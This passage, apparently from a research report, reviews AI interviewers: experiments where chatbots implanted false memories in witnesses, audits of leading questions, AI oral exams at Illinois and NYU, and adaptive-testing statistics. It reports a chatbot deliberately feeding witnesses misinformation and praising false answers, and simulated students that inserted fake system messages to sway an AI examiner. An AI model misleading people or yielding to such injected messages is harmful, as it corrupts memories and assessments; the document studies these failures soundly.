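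In *Slip Through the Chat*, the same group (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with different material. They had 180 people read an article. Some then read a misleading summary of it, and others discussed it with a chatbot that slipped false information into the conversation. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the experiment tested only immediate recall of an article that had no particular personal relevance to its readers.

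AI can also create false memories without a conversation. The MIT Media Lab, where much of this work took place, reports an experiment in which people saw images and later saw altered versions of them. AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images roughly doubled false recollections compared with the unedited images.

### Chatbots that question witnesses without trying to mislead them

An early interview with a chatbot can also improve a witness's memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, showed 90 adults a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third of them answered questions from a chatbot called ChatCharlie and another third answered a human interviewer. The rest had no early interview. ChatCharlie asked set questions based on police guidance for England and Wales and collected the answers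 without assessing them.

A week later, a human interviewed everyone in depth. People who had used ChatCharlie recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those who had spoken to a person and 38 for those with no early interview. The ChatCharlie users made about as many errors as people with no early interview (6.6 against 6.0). Recalling an event soon afterwards tends to strengthen the memory, and here a chatbot helped people do that about as well as a person did.

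In both experiments, people were questioned about a shop robbery within minutes of watching a video of it, and one group was not interviewed. The results were opposite, most likely because ChatCharlie supplied no false details and gave no verdicts. But ChatCharlie's questions were fixed in advance, so a developer could check every one before any witness saw it, which isn't possible with an LLM that writes its own questions.

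Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, used ChatGPT-3.5 and 38 untrained university students to interview 78 children aged 6 to 8 who had each watched a short video of a man and a child. An assistant read ChatGPT's questions aloud. ChatGPT and the students had nearly identical instructions, which told them to ask open questions and warned that leading questions produce inaccurate answers.

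Even so, 63% of ChatGPT's questions were closed, such as "Did he wear a hat?", close to the students' 58%. Another 29% were more focused questions such as "What did they photograph?", which the researchers consider acceptable. Only one of its 435 questions was fully open, like "Tell me about his hat". Asking for open questions in the prompt wasn't enough for this model, although it dates from 2023 and newer ones may follow the instruction better.

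The children gave ChatGPT fewer false details in total than they gave the students, but ChatGPT asked about half as many questions, and the number of false details per question did not differ significantly. The researchers had no separate category for leading questions. A neutral yes-or-no question and one that suggested its own answer could both count as closed, so the results can't show how often ChatGPT led the children.

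HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), a news item from a European crime research institute affiliated with the United Nations, describes a newer comparison of LLMs and human interviewers. In the first of two experiments, children gave more detailed responses in the interviews led by an LLM. More detail helps an investigation only if it is accurate, and leading questions can produce false detail.

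### Counting leading questions in ordinary AI interviewers

Researchers have begun to count the leading questions asked by AI interviewers that weren't designed to mislead, and the count depends on how they define "leading". In *SparkMe*, Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026) built an AI interviewer for research and compared it with an existing one, MimiTalk, in interviews with 70 workers about AI in their jobs. They treat a question as leading if it steers the answer by introducing new content, building in an assumption or implicitly evaluating what the person has said. The robbery chatbot did all three when it asked about the car and then called the answer correct.

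Anugraha and colleagues had another LLM score how free the interviewers' questions were from such steering. The original scale had five points, but they merged the top three because their criteria were so similar. On the resulting three-point scale, SparkMe averaged 2.96 and MimiTalk 2.97, so at most about 4% of SparkMe's questions and 3% of MimiTalk's scored below 3. Only two SparkMe questions and three MimiTalk questions received the lowest score.

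One of those three was "Why do you feel that none of your tasks are suitable for automation?" This question is leading unless the worker has just said so, so whoever scores it, human or LLM, needs to see the earlier answers.

Human experts noticed more steering than these scores suggest. Five people with PhDs and experience in interview research or related fields rated 20 of the transcripts for how well the questions avoided imposing the interviewer's assumptions. SparkMe averaged 3.75 out of 5 and MimiTalk 4.20, a gap that could be due to chance. The experts found SparkMe much better at probing for detail, but they also commented on long, heavily framed questions that might restrict what people say. Such mild steering would hardly show up on an automated scale with its top three levels merged.

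Ivey and colleagues made a broader count of leading remarks in the trial described in the first section, which had 450 participants and five AI interviewers, including SparkMe and MimiTalk. Each interviewer questioned 30 people on each of three topics. All five ran on the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, so differences between them came mainly from their instructions and design. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the transcripts in ten-turn excerpts, which gave it the context needed to judge a question like MimiTalk's, and labelled each of the interviewer's remarks as leading or not leading.

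For leading questions, the judge's agreement with the experts was 0.70 and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good enough to compare interviewers over hundreds of transcripts, but a person should check any single question before anyone acts on its label. Ivey and colleagues plot the average number of leading questions for each interviewer but don't give the figures, so the SparkMe audit shows more clearly how rare leading questions are.

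Neither count was designed to catch the robbery chatbot's kind of verdict. Ivey and colleagues' judge counts affirmation and encouragement separately, as support and rapport, which is reasonable for a research interview. But the robbery chatbot told the witness, "Your attention to this detail is commendable", just after confirming a car that never existed, and that remark would probably count as support. The SparkMe definition comes closer because it includes implicit evaluation, and one of the SparkMe questions with the lowest score begins "It's great to hear you've had positive experiences". When an interviewer also judges, an audit should separately count every remark that indicates whether an answer was right or welcome, including a friendly "exactly".

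Counting an interviewer's leading questions can sometimes be done without human interviewees. Ivey and colleagues repeated their 15 studies, one for each combination of interviewer and topic, with LLMs playing the participants. Each simulated participant had 200 invented memories and set levels of traits such as talkativeness and willingness to share private matters. Across the 15 pairs of studies, the number of leading questions in the simulated interviews correlated at 0.98 with the number in the real ones. The correlation for participants' comfort was only 0.60, probably because leading questions come from the interviewer, which was the same in both settings, while comfort depends on the participant.

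For the same reason, simulated interviewees can help auditors find leading questions but can't show what those questions do to human memory. Ivey and colleagues' instructions for a simulated participant with a poor memory describe someone who often accepts details that a question assumes. If that participant agreed that the robbers had come by car, it would only be following its instructions.

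## Two AI oral exams: who gets credit for the examiner's hints

The robbery chatbot in the previous section gave witnesses false details. An examiner's hints are usually true, so they don't damage a student's memory, and the student may even learn from them. But the hints can still distort the grade if the student gets credit for them. Two American universities ran AI oral exams in 2025 and 2026 and graded them differently. At the University of Illinois, a hidden model graded students during the conversation and sent the interviewer instructions on what to do next. At New York University (NYU), one AI held the conversation and three others graded the transcript afterwards.

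### An interviewer without the answers

The Illinois exam by Challen and Zilles is a typed chat in several parts. In some parts, students explain something, such as how the Turing test works (a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation). In others, they defend a position or reflect on how the course changed their thinking.

Two AI agents, both running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, share the work. The interviewer talks to the student. The evaluator stays hidden and has the rubric and the reference answers. Every turn follows the same steps:

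1. The student sends a message.
2. The evaluator reads the whole conversation and updates its mark on each criterion.
3. The evaluator writes guidance for the interviewer, such as "ask the student to elaborate".
4. The interviewer writes the next question. It sees only the conversation, the guidance, and the title and general goal of the current part.

Challen and Zilles give two reasons for this design. A single agent that has to hold a natural conversation and track a rubric tends to do neither well. And because the interviewer isn't given the answers, a student can't talk it into revealing them.

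The design keeps the answer key away from the student but does not fully separate questioning from judging. The evaluator both grades the answers and decides whether to probe further or move on, so its ongoing assessment still influences the questions.

The rubric has a rule about hints. For the Turing test, one criterion is the setup, in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine. The student can reach three levels:

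- **Met:** the student volunteers the full setup after at most a general prompt, such as "what is the structure of a Turing test".
- **Partially met:** the student names only some of the participants, or needs a specific question, such as "who participates in the test?"
- **Not started:** the student adds nothing to what the interviewer supplied, or describes something else entirely.

The evaluator combines these marks into an overall grade of Excellent, Satisfactory, Needs Improvement or Unsatisfactory. As in the database example in the first section, a prompted answer counts for less than a volunteered one.

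### Eleven simulated students and an invented topic

Before any real student took the exam, Challen and Zilles tried it on 11 simulated students, each an LLM instructed on what it knew and how to behave. Four were cooperative, and each knew enough to earn a particular grade. A fifth knew everything but started with a shallow answer and added detail whenever the interviewer asked a general question, such as "can you say more?"

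The other six knew nothing and should have failed. One demanded the answers and repeated them back, and another confidently made things up. The rest gave very short replies, changed the subject, inserted fake system messages or used psychological pressure.

The researchers had trouble testing these students on real course material, because an LLM playing a student who has never heard of the Turing test may still reveal what it learned about the test in training. They therefore invented a topic, the Korvath Procedure, a supposed method for deciding whether a simulated ecosystem can sustain itself. Everything each simulated student knew about the procedure came from its instructions.

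All 11 students received the intended grade, and the conversations passed all 619 automated checks, including checks that the interviewer hadn't leaked reference material. But the researchers had revised the system until it behaved as they wanted, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that the exam could handle these 11 students, but not how it would treat a student with a different style.

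The tests were more useful for detecting problems after a change. During the semester, the researchers noticed that the evaluator ended conversations once students had met most of the criteria, so a capable student with a satisfactory first answer never got the follow-ups needed for the top grade. The researchers told the evaluator to keep probing until the student had met every criterion or stopped improving. This changed only the rule for when to stop, but it led the evaluator to give the weaker simulated students the wrong grades. The tests revealed this before real students used the new version.

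The invented topic also understates the risk that the interviewer will leak answers. An interviewer can't hint at the details of the Korvath Procedure unless someone gives it those details. But GPT-5.2 can already explain the Turing test, so in a real exam the interviewer could supply part of the answer without seeing the rubric. A test for leaks should therefore include real topics too, even though simulated students are harder to control on them.

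### Twenty top grades, then two

In spring 2026, the 11 students of a seminar on AI literacy took the exam. They could repeat three practice assignments as often as they liked, and at the end of the semester they took a supervised version on locked-down computers. None of the AI's grades counted towards the course. The students completed 41 attempts, typically lasting between 19 and 30 minutes depending on the assignment, with about seven messages from the student. One attempt received no grade because of a technical failure. The live evaluator gave the other 40 attempts these grades:

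- Excellent: 20
- Satisfactory: 10
- Needs Improvement: 5
- Unsatisfactory: 5

No student asked for a re-grade, and the instructor read none of the transcripts during the semester. The researchers audited the grades afterwards by having Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, do a second read of every attempt. It received the rubric, the live evaluator's grading rules and the transcript, cut off before any grade appeared.

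Claude gave the top grade, Excellent, to only 2 of the 40 attempts. Its grade matched the live evaluator's exactly in 35% of cases and was within one level in 80%. At least 18 of the 26 mismatches must be attempts that the live evaluator graded Excellent and Claude did not.

To check whether Claude was simply a harsher grader, Challen and Zilles repeated the second read with GPT-5.2, the model that had graded the students live. GPT-5.2 matched its own live grades only about a third of the time, but it matched Claude's in 65% of cases and came within one level of them in 39 out of 40. The gap therefore came from the live grading process, in which the evaluator built up its marks turn by turn, and not from a difference between the models. The live evaluator had apparently given too much credit for points that students made only after detailed follow-ups.

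The live evaluator reread the conversation at every turn, so it could have noticed the prompting, but it also carried its earlier marks forward, which can let mistakes accumulate. Suppose it has a 10% chance of wrongly upgrading a prompted point after each of seven messages and never reverses an upgrade. The probability of a wrong upgrade by the end is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. An equally error-prone judge that reads the transcript only once has a 10% chance. These figures are invented, but the system saves the evaluator's marks after every turn, so its designers could count how often marks rose and fell.

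The exam's stated policy is that the weakest part determines the overall grade, which can widen the gap further. In a hypothetical exam with three parts, a judge that independently gives each part the top mark 80% of the time would give the top overall grade to 51% of attempts (0.8³), while a judge that does so 40% of the time would give it to 6%. The drop from 20 top grades to 2 may therefore reflect a much smaller difference in how the two judges assessed each answer.

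Some of the second read's strictness may also have been unrelated to hints. When Claude lowered a top grade, it cited both the rule about prompting and the rarity of the top grade. An expectation that few students should do very well is not evidence about a particular transcript, and these students could practise as often as they liked, so more of them may have done very well.

### The prompted knower

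None of the 11 simulated students resembled the students whose grades had changed in the audit, so Challen and Zilles added another, the "prompted knower". It knows everything about the topic but volunteers nothing and reveals one fact per question. Under the rubric, it should receive no more than Satisfactory. The live evaluator gave it Excellent and marked every criterion as met.

In the conversation, the student's short answers left criteria unmet, so the evaluator asked for more probing and included terms from the reference answer in its guidance. The interviewer's questions then revealed part of the answer, the student supplied the rest, and the evaluator gave the student full credit. In an exam on the Turing test, for example, the guidance might change from "ask for more about the setup" to "ask about the interrogator's role". On a second read of the whole transcript, the prompted knower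 received Needs Improvement, two levels lower.

The interviewer did not have the answer key, but it received free-text guidance from a model that did. LLMs often reveal too much when they try to help. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had LLMs and people act as teachers who watched a simulated student work on a problem and could step in once with a message. On 30 brain teasers, 14.2% of the LLMs' messages revealed the full solution, compared with 5.4% of the human teachers'. Another 45.1% of the LLMs' messages and 29.7% of the humans' nearly gave it away.

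That experiment included GPT-5.2, the model both Illinois agents used. Across the three kinds of problem tested, it intervened on 98% of the problems the student would have solved alone. Teo and colleagues asked the models to teach, which calls for more help than examining does. Still, telling the models to intervene only when truly necessary produced similar results, which suggests that a general instruction to hold back won't reliably prevent hints.

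The right grade for the prompted knower is less obvious. The simulated student that elaborated when asked "can you say more?" also knew everything, and it received Excellent. The two differed only in how they talked. It's reasonable to count a student's willingness to elaborate in an exam about explaining ideas. But in an exam meant to measure knowledge, doing so penalises shy students and perhaps those who are less fluent in the language. Du and colleagues found a similar problem with modest people who leave skills out of their self-descriptions.

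The rule can also penalize students for the examiner's mistakes. Suppose a student could have answered a general question, but the examiner asks a specific one that gives away half the answer. The student's reply is now weak evidence, and a careful grader is right to discount it, but the student never got the chance to do better. An examiner should therefore ask every student at least one general follow-up before anything specific, and a grader should note when this didn't happen.

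### Two human graders and the question of who was right

The two researchers also graded ten of the attempts, independently and without seeing the AI's grades. They deliberately included many on which the AI graders disagreed.

| Graders compared | Same grade | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Live evaluator and Claude's second read | 14 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Claude's and GPT-5.2's second reads | 26 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
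| The same two second reads, on the ten attempts | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The two human graders, on the ten attempts | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On one attempt, one researcher gave Excellent and the other gave Needs Improvement, partly because they combined the parts of the exam differently. One approach averaged the parts, while the stated policy used the weakest. Applying one method to all ten attempts removed half of their disagreement. The rest came from how strictly each researcher judged whether a student had made a point unprompted, which the AI graders had also differed on.

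The human grades don't show which AI grades were right. One researcher was more lenient than both second reads. The other, who had designed the system and written the rubric, was stricter and closer to them. The live grades fell within the two humans' range, at the lenient end. Ten attempts are also very few. Even if they had been a random sample, agreement on 6 out of 10 would be compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Challen and Zilles caution that their audit shows that AI graders disagree systematically, but not which of them is correct.

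The prompted knower's knowledge and behaviour were set in advance, so the rubric sets a definite upper limit on its grade. The live evaluator graded it above that limit. This shows that turn-by-turn grading can give credit for the examiner's own hints, but not how many of the 20 top grades were too high.

For the next version, Challen and Zilles plan to use the live marks only to steer the conversation. A second read of the whole transcript will set the official grade, and an instructor will review attempts where the two disagree. The instructor's workload will depend on what counts as disagreement. Of the 40 audited attempts, the instructor would have reviewed 26 if every difference counted, and 8 if only differences of two or more levels did.

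A reader of the whole transcript can also notice things that nobody asked about. One AI judge pointed out a "marked register shift" between a student's casual messages and polished answers, which may mean the student was copying from another AI. But this second reader can't ask follow-up questions, so under the exam's original stopping rule, it would have had no way to tell a student who knew more from one who had nothing to add.

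### NYU's voice exam and its lenient rules

Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at NYU's Stern School of Business, wanted to know whether students understood the projects they had submitted. He and a fellow instructor, Konstantinos Rizakos, replaced the final exam in a course on managing AI products with a spoken conversation with an AI. Thirty-six students took it in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. They connected from home and answered questions about their team's project and a case from the course.

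The AI that asked the questions did not grade the answers. *You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam* (Gecker, 2026) reports that it gave students clues, criticism and praise when they stumbled, and that Ipeirotis graded the exams separately with the help of AI. This separates questioning from grading more fully than the Illinois exam does, because no running grade steers the questions.

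However, the NYU interviewer had more information it could reveal. Its instructions included summaries of the cases, with the main lesson of each. It was also instructed to simplify the question for a student who was lost, for example by suggesting an A/B test (a comparison of two versions of a product) and asking what the control would be. The rubric's experimentation criterion included A/B testing and controls, so a student could be given the method as a hint and then get credit for completing it.

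The instructors had noticed that the interviewer sometimes confused students, and they told the graders to allow for it. If the interviewer asked several questions at once, graders had to assess only the ones the student answered. If it changed a question when the student asked to hear it again, an answer to either version counted. But the instructions had no equivalent of the Illinois rule on hints, so they didn't correct for questions that were too helpful.

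The exam has since become a service for teachers at any university. Its website, NYU Stern's *Viva*, has a sample grade in which a hint could easily pass for an ordinary follow-up. In the example, which uses a synthetic student voice, a student named Maya has to decide which hospital patients nurses should call when there isn't time to call everyone. She suggests the patients at highest risk of being readmitted. The examiner asks, "Is the highest-risk patient always the one a call helps most?" Maya replies that the nurses should call patients for whom the call "actually... changes something".

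All three AI graders give Maya 3 out of 4 for this, with a note that she got there "after one follow-up". But the follow-up had already drawn the distinction between being at high risk and benefiting from a call, and its wording suggested that the answer was no. Maya deserves some credit for putting the idea in her own words, but less than if she had found it herself. A neutral follow-up, such as "How would you check that those are the right patients to call?", would have left her to find it.

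### What agreement between three graders can show

NYU's graders are Claude, Gemini and GPT-5. Each first scores the transcript independently on five criteria, giving up to four points for each, and quotes evidence for its scores. Each then reads the other two assessments, without being told which models wrote them, and defends or revises its own. A final model, the chair, writes the grade and feedback.

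Gemini consistently gave the highest marks at first, but its marks moved towards those of the other two after it read their assessments. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's average lead over Claude at first (out of 20 points) | 3.25 | 1.97 |
| The same lead after revision | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| Agreement of all three on the total score, after revision | 0.83 | 0.95 |
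| Agreement of Claude and GPT-5 on the total score, after revision | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Older figures for the autumn group still circulate. The Decoder's *NYU professor fights AI cheating with AI-powered oral exams* reported that 60% of the ratings were within one point of each other after the models consulted. The instructors' later analysis of both groups replaces those figures.

High agreement means that the grade depends little on which of the three models does the grading. It doesn't show that the grade is correct, as the instructors acknowledge. One reason is that all three models read the same transcript, so if a question gave Maya half of her answer, all three can give her too much credit. Adding more graders wouldn't help. To find out how much the interviewer influenced the answers, the instructors would have to examine the same student twice, with different questions or a different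 interviewer.

Another reason is that the figures describe agreement after the models had read one another's scores. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested the effect of this on a panel of seven LLM judges deciding whether computer programs were correct. Running the programs showed which verdicts were right. On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict throughout, the judges were unanimous 39.5% of the time when they voted alone. After they read one another's verdicts and short reasons once, this rose to 95.2%, but their accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

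The panel's mistakes also became harder to spot after discussion. At first, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge disagreed on 16 of them. After three rounds of discussion, the majority was wrong about 22, and all of those verdicts were unanimous, so checking split votes would no longer have caught any of the mistakes.

The other judges' arguments explain only part of this. On 280 of the programs, asking the judges to look again carefully, without showing them any other verdicts, produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity. When Shu showed the judges random verdicts with generic reasons, 89.5% of their changes followed the random majority. So judges may converge because they reconsider, because they follow the majority, or because an argument persuades them, and the final scores look the same in each case.

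The NYU instructors believe that their graders were reasoning and not just copying. In one example, a grader lowered two of its scores after accepting points the other graders had made. It left two more unchanged and cited the transcript each time. It wrote, for instance, that estimating 60 instead of 62.5 in mental arithmetic still showed a good understanding of the trade-off. This is better evidence of reasoning than scores that drift towards the average, but it is one example, and a model can write good reasons for a choice it has already made.

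In *Who Convinced Whom*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested how often that happens. They had copies of a model read one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, then forced each copy to answer before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B changed its answer after reading the others, the forced answer already matched its final one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when it changed its answer after reconsidering alone. Two other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The written reasons often came after the decision, although the arguments the model had read could still have influenced that decision.

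Requiring an AI judge to give reasons may not stop an earlier score from influencing its own either. On one summarisation task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that a note with a low earlier score reduced GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points. When they told it to analyse each criterion step by step first, the reduction grew to 0.63.

None of these experiments used oral exams. The programs in Shu's experiment were either right or wrong, while an exam score has several levels, and graders can reasonably disagree about it. Batra and colleagues used small models. The NYU instructors could test their own graders by having each one rescore a set of transcripts, sometimes without seeing the others' work and sometimes after seeing invented scores. If the invented scores shift the grades as much as real ones do, the discussion adds little beyond the first independent scores.

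The instructors and a teaching assistant also graded all 36 autumn exams independently, to compare the AI's grades with human ones. The instructor's overall grades were close to those of Gemini, the most generous of the three models. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor accepted most of their lower scores. This may have been sensible, since the instructor knew the course had covered some topics poorly and may have been making allowances. But someone who has just read a confident assessment with quotations can no longer check it independently. The instructors call the comparison informal and say a proper test would need experts who grade without seeing the AI's scores.

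This also affects which exams receive human attention. In spring 2026, the instructors' rule for flagging disagreement selected only one exam in 37. The service now flags an exam if, after discussion, the graders still differ by more than two points on a criterion or three on the total. If discussion removes disagreement without removing errors, a check made afterward can miss exams that were graded wrongly.

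The first, independent scores would be a better basis for flagging if each model's usual difference were subtracted first. Gemini began 3.25 points above Claude on average in the autumn, so a three-point limit would have flagged a large share of the exams just because Gemini's scores usually ran higher. After the subtraction, the flagged exams would be those on which the graders disagreed more than usual. NYU Stern also lets teachers check a sample of unflagged grades. Random checks can find errors that all three graders share. By default, no student sees a grade until the teacher releases it.

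### Limits that instructions did not enforce

The most damaging fault in the autumn exam was that the interviewer asked several questions at once. Its instructions prohibited this and included an example of the mistake, but 31% of its turns with questions contained two or more. A student told Gecker that the multiple questions were confusing and the conversation felt choppy.

In spring, the instructors added a program that detected such turns and asked the model to rewrite each as a single question. The share of such turns fell to 11%, and turns with three or more questions almost disappeared. The proportion of surveyed students who found the questions clear rose from 33% to 78%. The instructors had also made several other changes, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the program.

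Asking several questions at once also makes an answer harder to grade. If the interviewer asks about a product's users, its main measure of success and a possible side effect, and the student discusses only the users, a grader can't tell from the transcript whether the student knew the rest. The NYU rule of grading only what the student answered avoids an unfair penalty, but it lets a student choose the easiest question.

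Three other problems had the same cause, a limit that existed only as an instruction or that the software didn't enforce:

- **Repeating a question:** Students who asked to hear a question again often got a different one. Telling the model to repeat itself exactly reduced the problem but didn't end it.
- **Waiting for an answer:** The interviewer's instructions told it to wait ten seconds before asking whether the student was still there. The voice software treated five seconds of silence as a problem, and the software's setting prevailed. The instructors raised it to 15 seconds, students still felt interrupted, and the next version will wait 30.
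- **Choosing a case at random:** The model had eight cases to choose from and picked the same one in 6 of 7 exams. After the instructors removed that case, it picked another in 14 of 22. In spring, ordinary code made the draw. All eight cases came up, and none appeared in more than 8 of the 37 exams.

The instructors concluded that developers should enforce such limits in the system's architecture and not rely on prompts. The same lesson applies to the Illinois exam. Its architecture kept the rubric out of the interviewer's prompt, and that limit worked for what it covered. But the exam relied on the evaluator to follow instructions to keep answers out of its guidance, and the prompted knower showed that this was not enough.

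One way to close it would be to replace the free-text guidance with a short menu, such as "ask for more detail", "ask for an example" and "move on". The evaluator could not then pass on terms from the answer key. The questions would probably become less informative, though, because the evaluator could no longer ask the interviewer to clear up a particular ambiguity.

Another way would be to check each question before the student sees it. A program can look for terms from the answer key that the student hasn't used yet, much as the Illinois tests already look for leaked phrases. It would miss a hint in different words, like the one Maya received, so a separate LLM would have to look for those, as one did with finished transcripts in the trial by Ivey and colleagues. This would add cost and a short delay to every turn, but the interviewer could rewrite the question while the student still had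 a chance to answer unaided.

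## Adaptive follow-up questions: when they help and when they bias the result

The more a well-chosen follow-up question adds, the more an exam would lose by limiting its follow-ups to a fixed menu. It also matters whether choosing questions based on earlier answers biases the result. Statisticians have studied both issues for decades in computerized adaptive tests, in which a program chooses each question this way.

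### Choosing the question that should reduce uncertainty most

Suppose an interviewer wants to learn θ, some fact about a person, and has a probability for each possible value of θ. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain those probabilities are. For a yes-or-no matter, it is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected information gain of a question x is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer y:

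EIG(x) = H[p(θ)] − E_y H[p(θ | y, x)]

The interviewer doesn't know the answer yet, so it averages over the possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is. The same quantity can be written in terms of the answer:

EIG(x) = H[p(y | x)] − E_θ H[p(y | θ, x)]

This version takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if θ were known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a game of 20 Questions in which the player already knows that the mystery person is a man born in the 20th century.

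| Next question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the player knew who it was | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Was this person born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The player can't predict the answer to the question about metal, but knowing who the person is would barely help them predict it, so asking it wastes a turn.

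The formula also explains why a neutral follow-up was better than a leading one in the database example from the first section. After the open question failed, there was about a 30% chance that the candidate knew the point. With the probabilities from that example, the expected gain is 0.19 bits for "Can you say more?" and 0.07 bits for "Would an index help?" An interviewer that calculated this correctly would choose the neutral question without needing a rule against leading ones.

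Adaptive tests use a simpler calculation. As Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, set out, a common model gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people just above that difficulty from people just below it. The test usually asks the remaining question with the highest value of a²P(1 − P) at the current estimate of θ. P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, so among equally discriminating questions, the test prefers one that the person has an even chance of getting right.

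Adaptive questioning can save a lot of questions. Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, quote a comparison in which 15 adaptive questions on mathematics had a reliability of 0.93, against 0.89 for 25 questions on paper. The method is weakest at the start. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the statistics behind such tests, points out that the best question for the estimated ability may provide little information about the true ability while the two are still far apart.

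An adaptive test has a bank of questions that many people have already answered. An LLM interviewer usually has no such bank, so Choudhury and colleagues used the LLM instead. At each turn, the LLM lists possible values of θ, and the software discards those that conflict with earlier answers. The LLM then proposes questions and predicts the answer to each one under each remaining value. The software calculates each question's expected gain and asks the one with the highest.

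In 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the LLM to ask an informative question. With GPT-4o guessing animals, it succeeded in 93% of games. When the researchers kept the calculation but didn't discard the conflicting possibilities, success fell to 25%. The LLM often proposed animals that earlier answers had ruled out, and this got worse as the history of questions and answers grew. When the LLM saw the same candidate questions but picked the one it judged most informative, success was 70%.

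*On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) describes an interviewer that relies on that kind of judgement. An LLM scores each view it might ask a person about, based partly on which earlier guesses on the same topic the person confirmed, and the system picks the highest-scoring view. The simulation assumes that the interviewer then asks an appropriate question. This makes it easier to compare how well different LLMs choose what to ask about, but it leaves out the wording, which is what makes a question leading.

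### Why the choice of question can cancel out

It seems unfair to compare two people who answered different questions, especially when a running assessment chose them. But a judge can allow for this exactly if certain conditions hold. Write h for the history before each turn, q for the question and a for the answer. The probability of a whole transcript for a person with ability θ is then

P(transcript | θ) = ∏ P(q_t | h_(t−1)) × P(a_t | q_t, h_(t−1), θ),

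where the product runs over the turns t. The first factor is the interviewer's probability of asking that question after that history. If the interviewer goes only by the history, this factor doesn't contain θ. It is the same for an able person and a less able one, so it cancels when the judge compares how well different values of θ explain the transcript.

Consider the candidate who misses the open question about the database and then mentions an index after "Can you say more?" Let r be the interviewer's probability of asking that follow-up after a miss. The probability of this transcript is 0.40 × r × 0.50 for candidates who know the point and 0.95 × r × 0.05 for those who don't. Since r cancels, the ratio is about 4.2 whether the interviewer follows up on every miss or on one in ten. Starting from even chances, this ratio gives the 81% in the first section.

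Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities and traits, established in the 1990s that a judge can ignore how an adaptive test selected its questions when estimating ability. *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models* (van Rijn, Ali and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem by Mislevy and Wu that implies this. *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015), for example, estimates ability by maximizing a sum with one term for each answer and no term for the selection. The usual assumption that answers are independent once ability is known had appeared to give wrong probabilities for adaptive tests, but *Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) showed that this paradox disappears once the notation includes the selection of questions.

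A running assessment can therefore steer an interview without biasing the judge, as long as everything in it is also in the record. It can still steer badly, as in the medical interviews by Kesmen and colleagues, where the questions left gaps in the evidence.

### Three conditions that an interview can break

The interviewer must have no information about the person that the judge lacks. Suppose half of all candidates are strong, and the interviewer has read a reference that the judge hasn't seen and therefore asks a certain hard question of 80% of strong candidates and 20% of weak ones. Strong candidates are now four times as likely to get the question, so the first factor no longer cancels. Of the candidates who get the question, 80% are strong, but a judge who ignores how it was chosen starts by assuming a 50% chance that the candidate is strong.

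The judge could correct for this by treating the hard question as a good sign. But then the candidate would be competing against a reference that nobody can contest, much as White had to respond to a judge's memory of a secret session. It is better to put the reference in the record or keep it from the interviewer. The same problem arises when the interviewer hears a tone of voice that the transcript omits.

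Private information can also distort a developer's estimates of how hard the questions are. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024), in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, distinguish between selecting questions based on earlier answers and based on outside information, such as a person's level of education. If an interviewer saves a question for people with weak résumés, few of them will answer it well, and the question will look harder than it is. Later candidates will then get too much credit for answering it. To avoid this, the analysis has to account for each person's group. If the interviewer chose questions using only recorded answers, an ordinary analysis of everyone together works, and splitting people by the questions they received introduces error.

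The questions must also not change the thing the judge is measuring. The robbery chatbot broke this condition by changing what witnesses remembered. A hint can break it in a milder way if a student learns from it, because the student then knows more at the end of the exam than at the start. A hint that only makes the right answer easier to guess is less of a problem, because the judge can allow for it in the second factor.

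The judge has to consider every question and answer, including those used only to choose the next question. Van Rijn and colleagues give an example with three questions. Everyone answers question A. People who get it wrong go on to an easy question, B, and people who get it right go on to a hard one, C. A judge who reads only the last answer may prefer someone who got B right to someone who got C wrong, even though the second person got A right and the first got it wrong.

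In the same example, an auditor who compares average results on B and C is comparing two different groups of people, because the test gives B only to people who got A wrong. Van Rijn and colleagues show that common statistical checks of a test's assumptions give wrong results for this reason and need adjusting, even though the ability estimates can be sound.

Deciding to stop also counts as choosing a question. When the Illinois exam stopped early, the judge could read the transcript without bias only by treating missing details as unknown rather than as things the student had failed to say.

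### Counting slips

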